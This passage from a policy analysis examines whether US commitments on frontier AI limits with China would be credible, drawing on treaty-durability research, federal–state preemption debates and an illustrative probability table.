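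This is some evidence that involving the Senate makes a promise more reliable. But an agreement can leave the list for harmless reasons. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), between the United States and the Soviet Union, left the list after it expired in December 2009. It had run its full 15 years, and a new treaty soon replaced it.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects mainly that Nyarko did not account for how long the parties had meant each agreement to last. Koremenos checked 76 agreements involving the United States, drawn from a random worldwide sample of 234. Executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a planned end date and to deal with subjects where unexpected events could change what each side gained. If governments use executive agreements for short-term business, those agreements will end sooner even if everyone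 complies with them.

Her example of a successful short agreement is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to keep prices up. Brazil wanted to keep its large share, while African producers expected to grow. An end date let both sides accept the quotas for a few years and then renegotiate. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% by 1983, but the cooperation continued. By contrast, the United States has joined human rights treaties that have no end date and required little change in its behavior.

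Koremenos's objection seriously weakens the claim that the treaty form itself makes promises last. It does not show that treaties and executive agreements are equally reliable, because she did not test whether governments kept the promises in her smaller sample. Presidents may also choose the treaty form when they already expect a promise to last, so treaties could be more durable even if Senate approval had no effect.

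Nyarko's comparison also does not cover recent US promises on frontier AI. He left out newer forms of agreement such as the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal, and the 2026 understandings with China are less formal than either. Even Senate approval does not guarantee that a commitment will last. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972 by 88 votes to 2, and President Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without asking the Senate again.

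### Three sources of doubt about a promise on AI

None of these theories was written about AI, so applying them to it requires inference. The three divisions in American authority affect a promise in different ways and need different remedies.

Doubts about US commitments that stem from the division of authority between federal and state governments are the easiest to remove. If Congress enacts an agreed duty for frontier developers, a state cannot exempt them from it. A state can put the United States in breach of an agreement mainly where compliance depends on state officials, for example to hand over incident reports, or where state law requires something the agreement forbids. Congress can solve the first problem by requiring companies to report directly to a federal agency, and the second by preempting that particular state rule.

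The main problem for a risk ceiling is the conflict between the President and Congress. In the next Senate, a treaty that every Democrat supported would need 11 Republican votes, while an ordinary statute would usually need four. Trump might win those votes more easily than a Democratic President could, since Republicans who distrust international rules may be more willing to trust him on China. But he has not asked Congress to limit frontier AI, so foreign governments have no congressional vote on such a limit to judge by.

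Even without a vote, another government would have a better idea of which agreements could win ratification before making its own concessions if leaders of both parties in the Senate joined the negotiations or published the terms they would accept. Martin recommends roughly this kind of early participation. It would also make it harder for a President to promise a limit insincerely and blame Congress afterwards.

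Doubt about the next administration most weakens promises that a President makes alone. The September dialogue and incident channel with China could end in January 2029 without any breach of international law, or sooner if Trump changed his mind. One such change has already happened on AI, when Trump's administration let the Seoul work on risk thresholds lapse. A statute would help because repealing it takes both houses and the President, or enough votes to override his veto. It would not help much if the next administration stopped enforcing it.

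A short agreement would also reduce this doubt, and Koremenos's argument suggests that it would suit AI. Nobody knows how dangerous frontier models will be in five years or how much computing power they will need, so governments have good reason to revisit the terms often. If Washington and Beijing agreed in 2027 to a limit that ended on 20 January 2029, it would expire before the next President could reverse it. In the model, the chance of avoiding a reversal by a later government would rise from 90% to 100%, and q from 0.73 to 0.81. But B might be smaller, because the danger would outlast the agreement.

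State law can make a change of President less damaging, because a new federal administration does not change California's government. If the President left an international agreement, developers would still have to follow California's SB 53. A foreign government should not rely on that too heavily, since California may amend the law at any time.

### One national rule, or no rule behind the promise

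The foreign policy argument for preemption is that other governments should be able to deal with one American authority. The Justice Department made a version of this argument when it accused California of running its own foreign policy by linking its carbon market with Quebec's. The National Governors Association takes the milder position that the federal government should handle national and international AI risks. The White House and Commerce Secretary Lutnick have asked for a single national standard for AI, but mainly to help American companies compete.

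The argument that divided authority weakens American commitments has some merit. A Chinese negotiator would find one federal law easier to understand than three state laws and a federal one. One agency could receive all the incident reports and pass on the serious ones. A state that required more than the United States had promised could also weaken the President's bargaining position.

The opposite worry is that Congress might remove the state laws without enacting a federal duty. The Center for American Progress, Butler and Nash all raised objections of this kind, but their concern was protection at home. The model implies something further, that a moratorium would also make a promise abroad less credible whenever a state duty matches that promise.

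The two arguments are compatible if Congress replaces the state laws it preempts. The table extends the earlier example, again with invented numbers. The assumptions are that a federal statute makes the legal power to act certain, and that matching state law, where it survives, would cover half of the remaining failures. The other government's threshold is still 0.75.

| Legal position | Confidence that the United States will comply | Does the other government agree? |
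| --- | --- | --- |
| No federal statute, and state laws removed | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73 | No |
| No federal statute, and matching state laws survive | 0.73 + half of 0.27 = 0.86 | Yes |
| Federal statute with a ceiling on state laws | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | Yes |
| Federal statute with a floor, and matching state laws survive | 0.81 + half of 0.19 = 0.90 | Yes |

The order of the middle two rows depends entirely on the chosen numbers. If state law covered a quarter of the failures instead of half, the ceiling would do slightly better than state law alone. When the promise is to limit risk, state law currently covers none of the failures, so the second row would be no better than the first.

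A federal statute with a ceiling is therefore better for credibility than no statute, and it may be better than state law alone. A floor adds some protection, because a state could still enforce a matching duty if a later administration lost interest. This supports the approach in Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. The protection would be weaker if federal and state duties differed so much that companies spent years in court over which one applied.

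Supporters of a ceiling could keep a single national rule and still get some of the same insurance by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal duty, as the July version of the bill would have done. But that insurance would end if a later Congress repealed the duty.

The order of concessions also matters. At Bonn, Germany and Japan acted first and trusted Carter to follow. A government that doubted the United States could instead ask Congress to pass the limit before restraining its own developers. The American law could be written to take effect only when the other country's did, so that neither side had to hold back alone. Congress would then have to decide what it would approve before anyone relied on the President's word.
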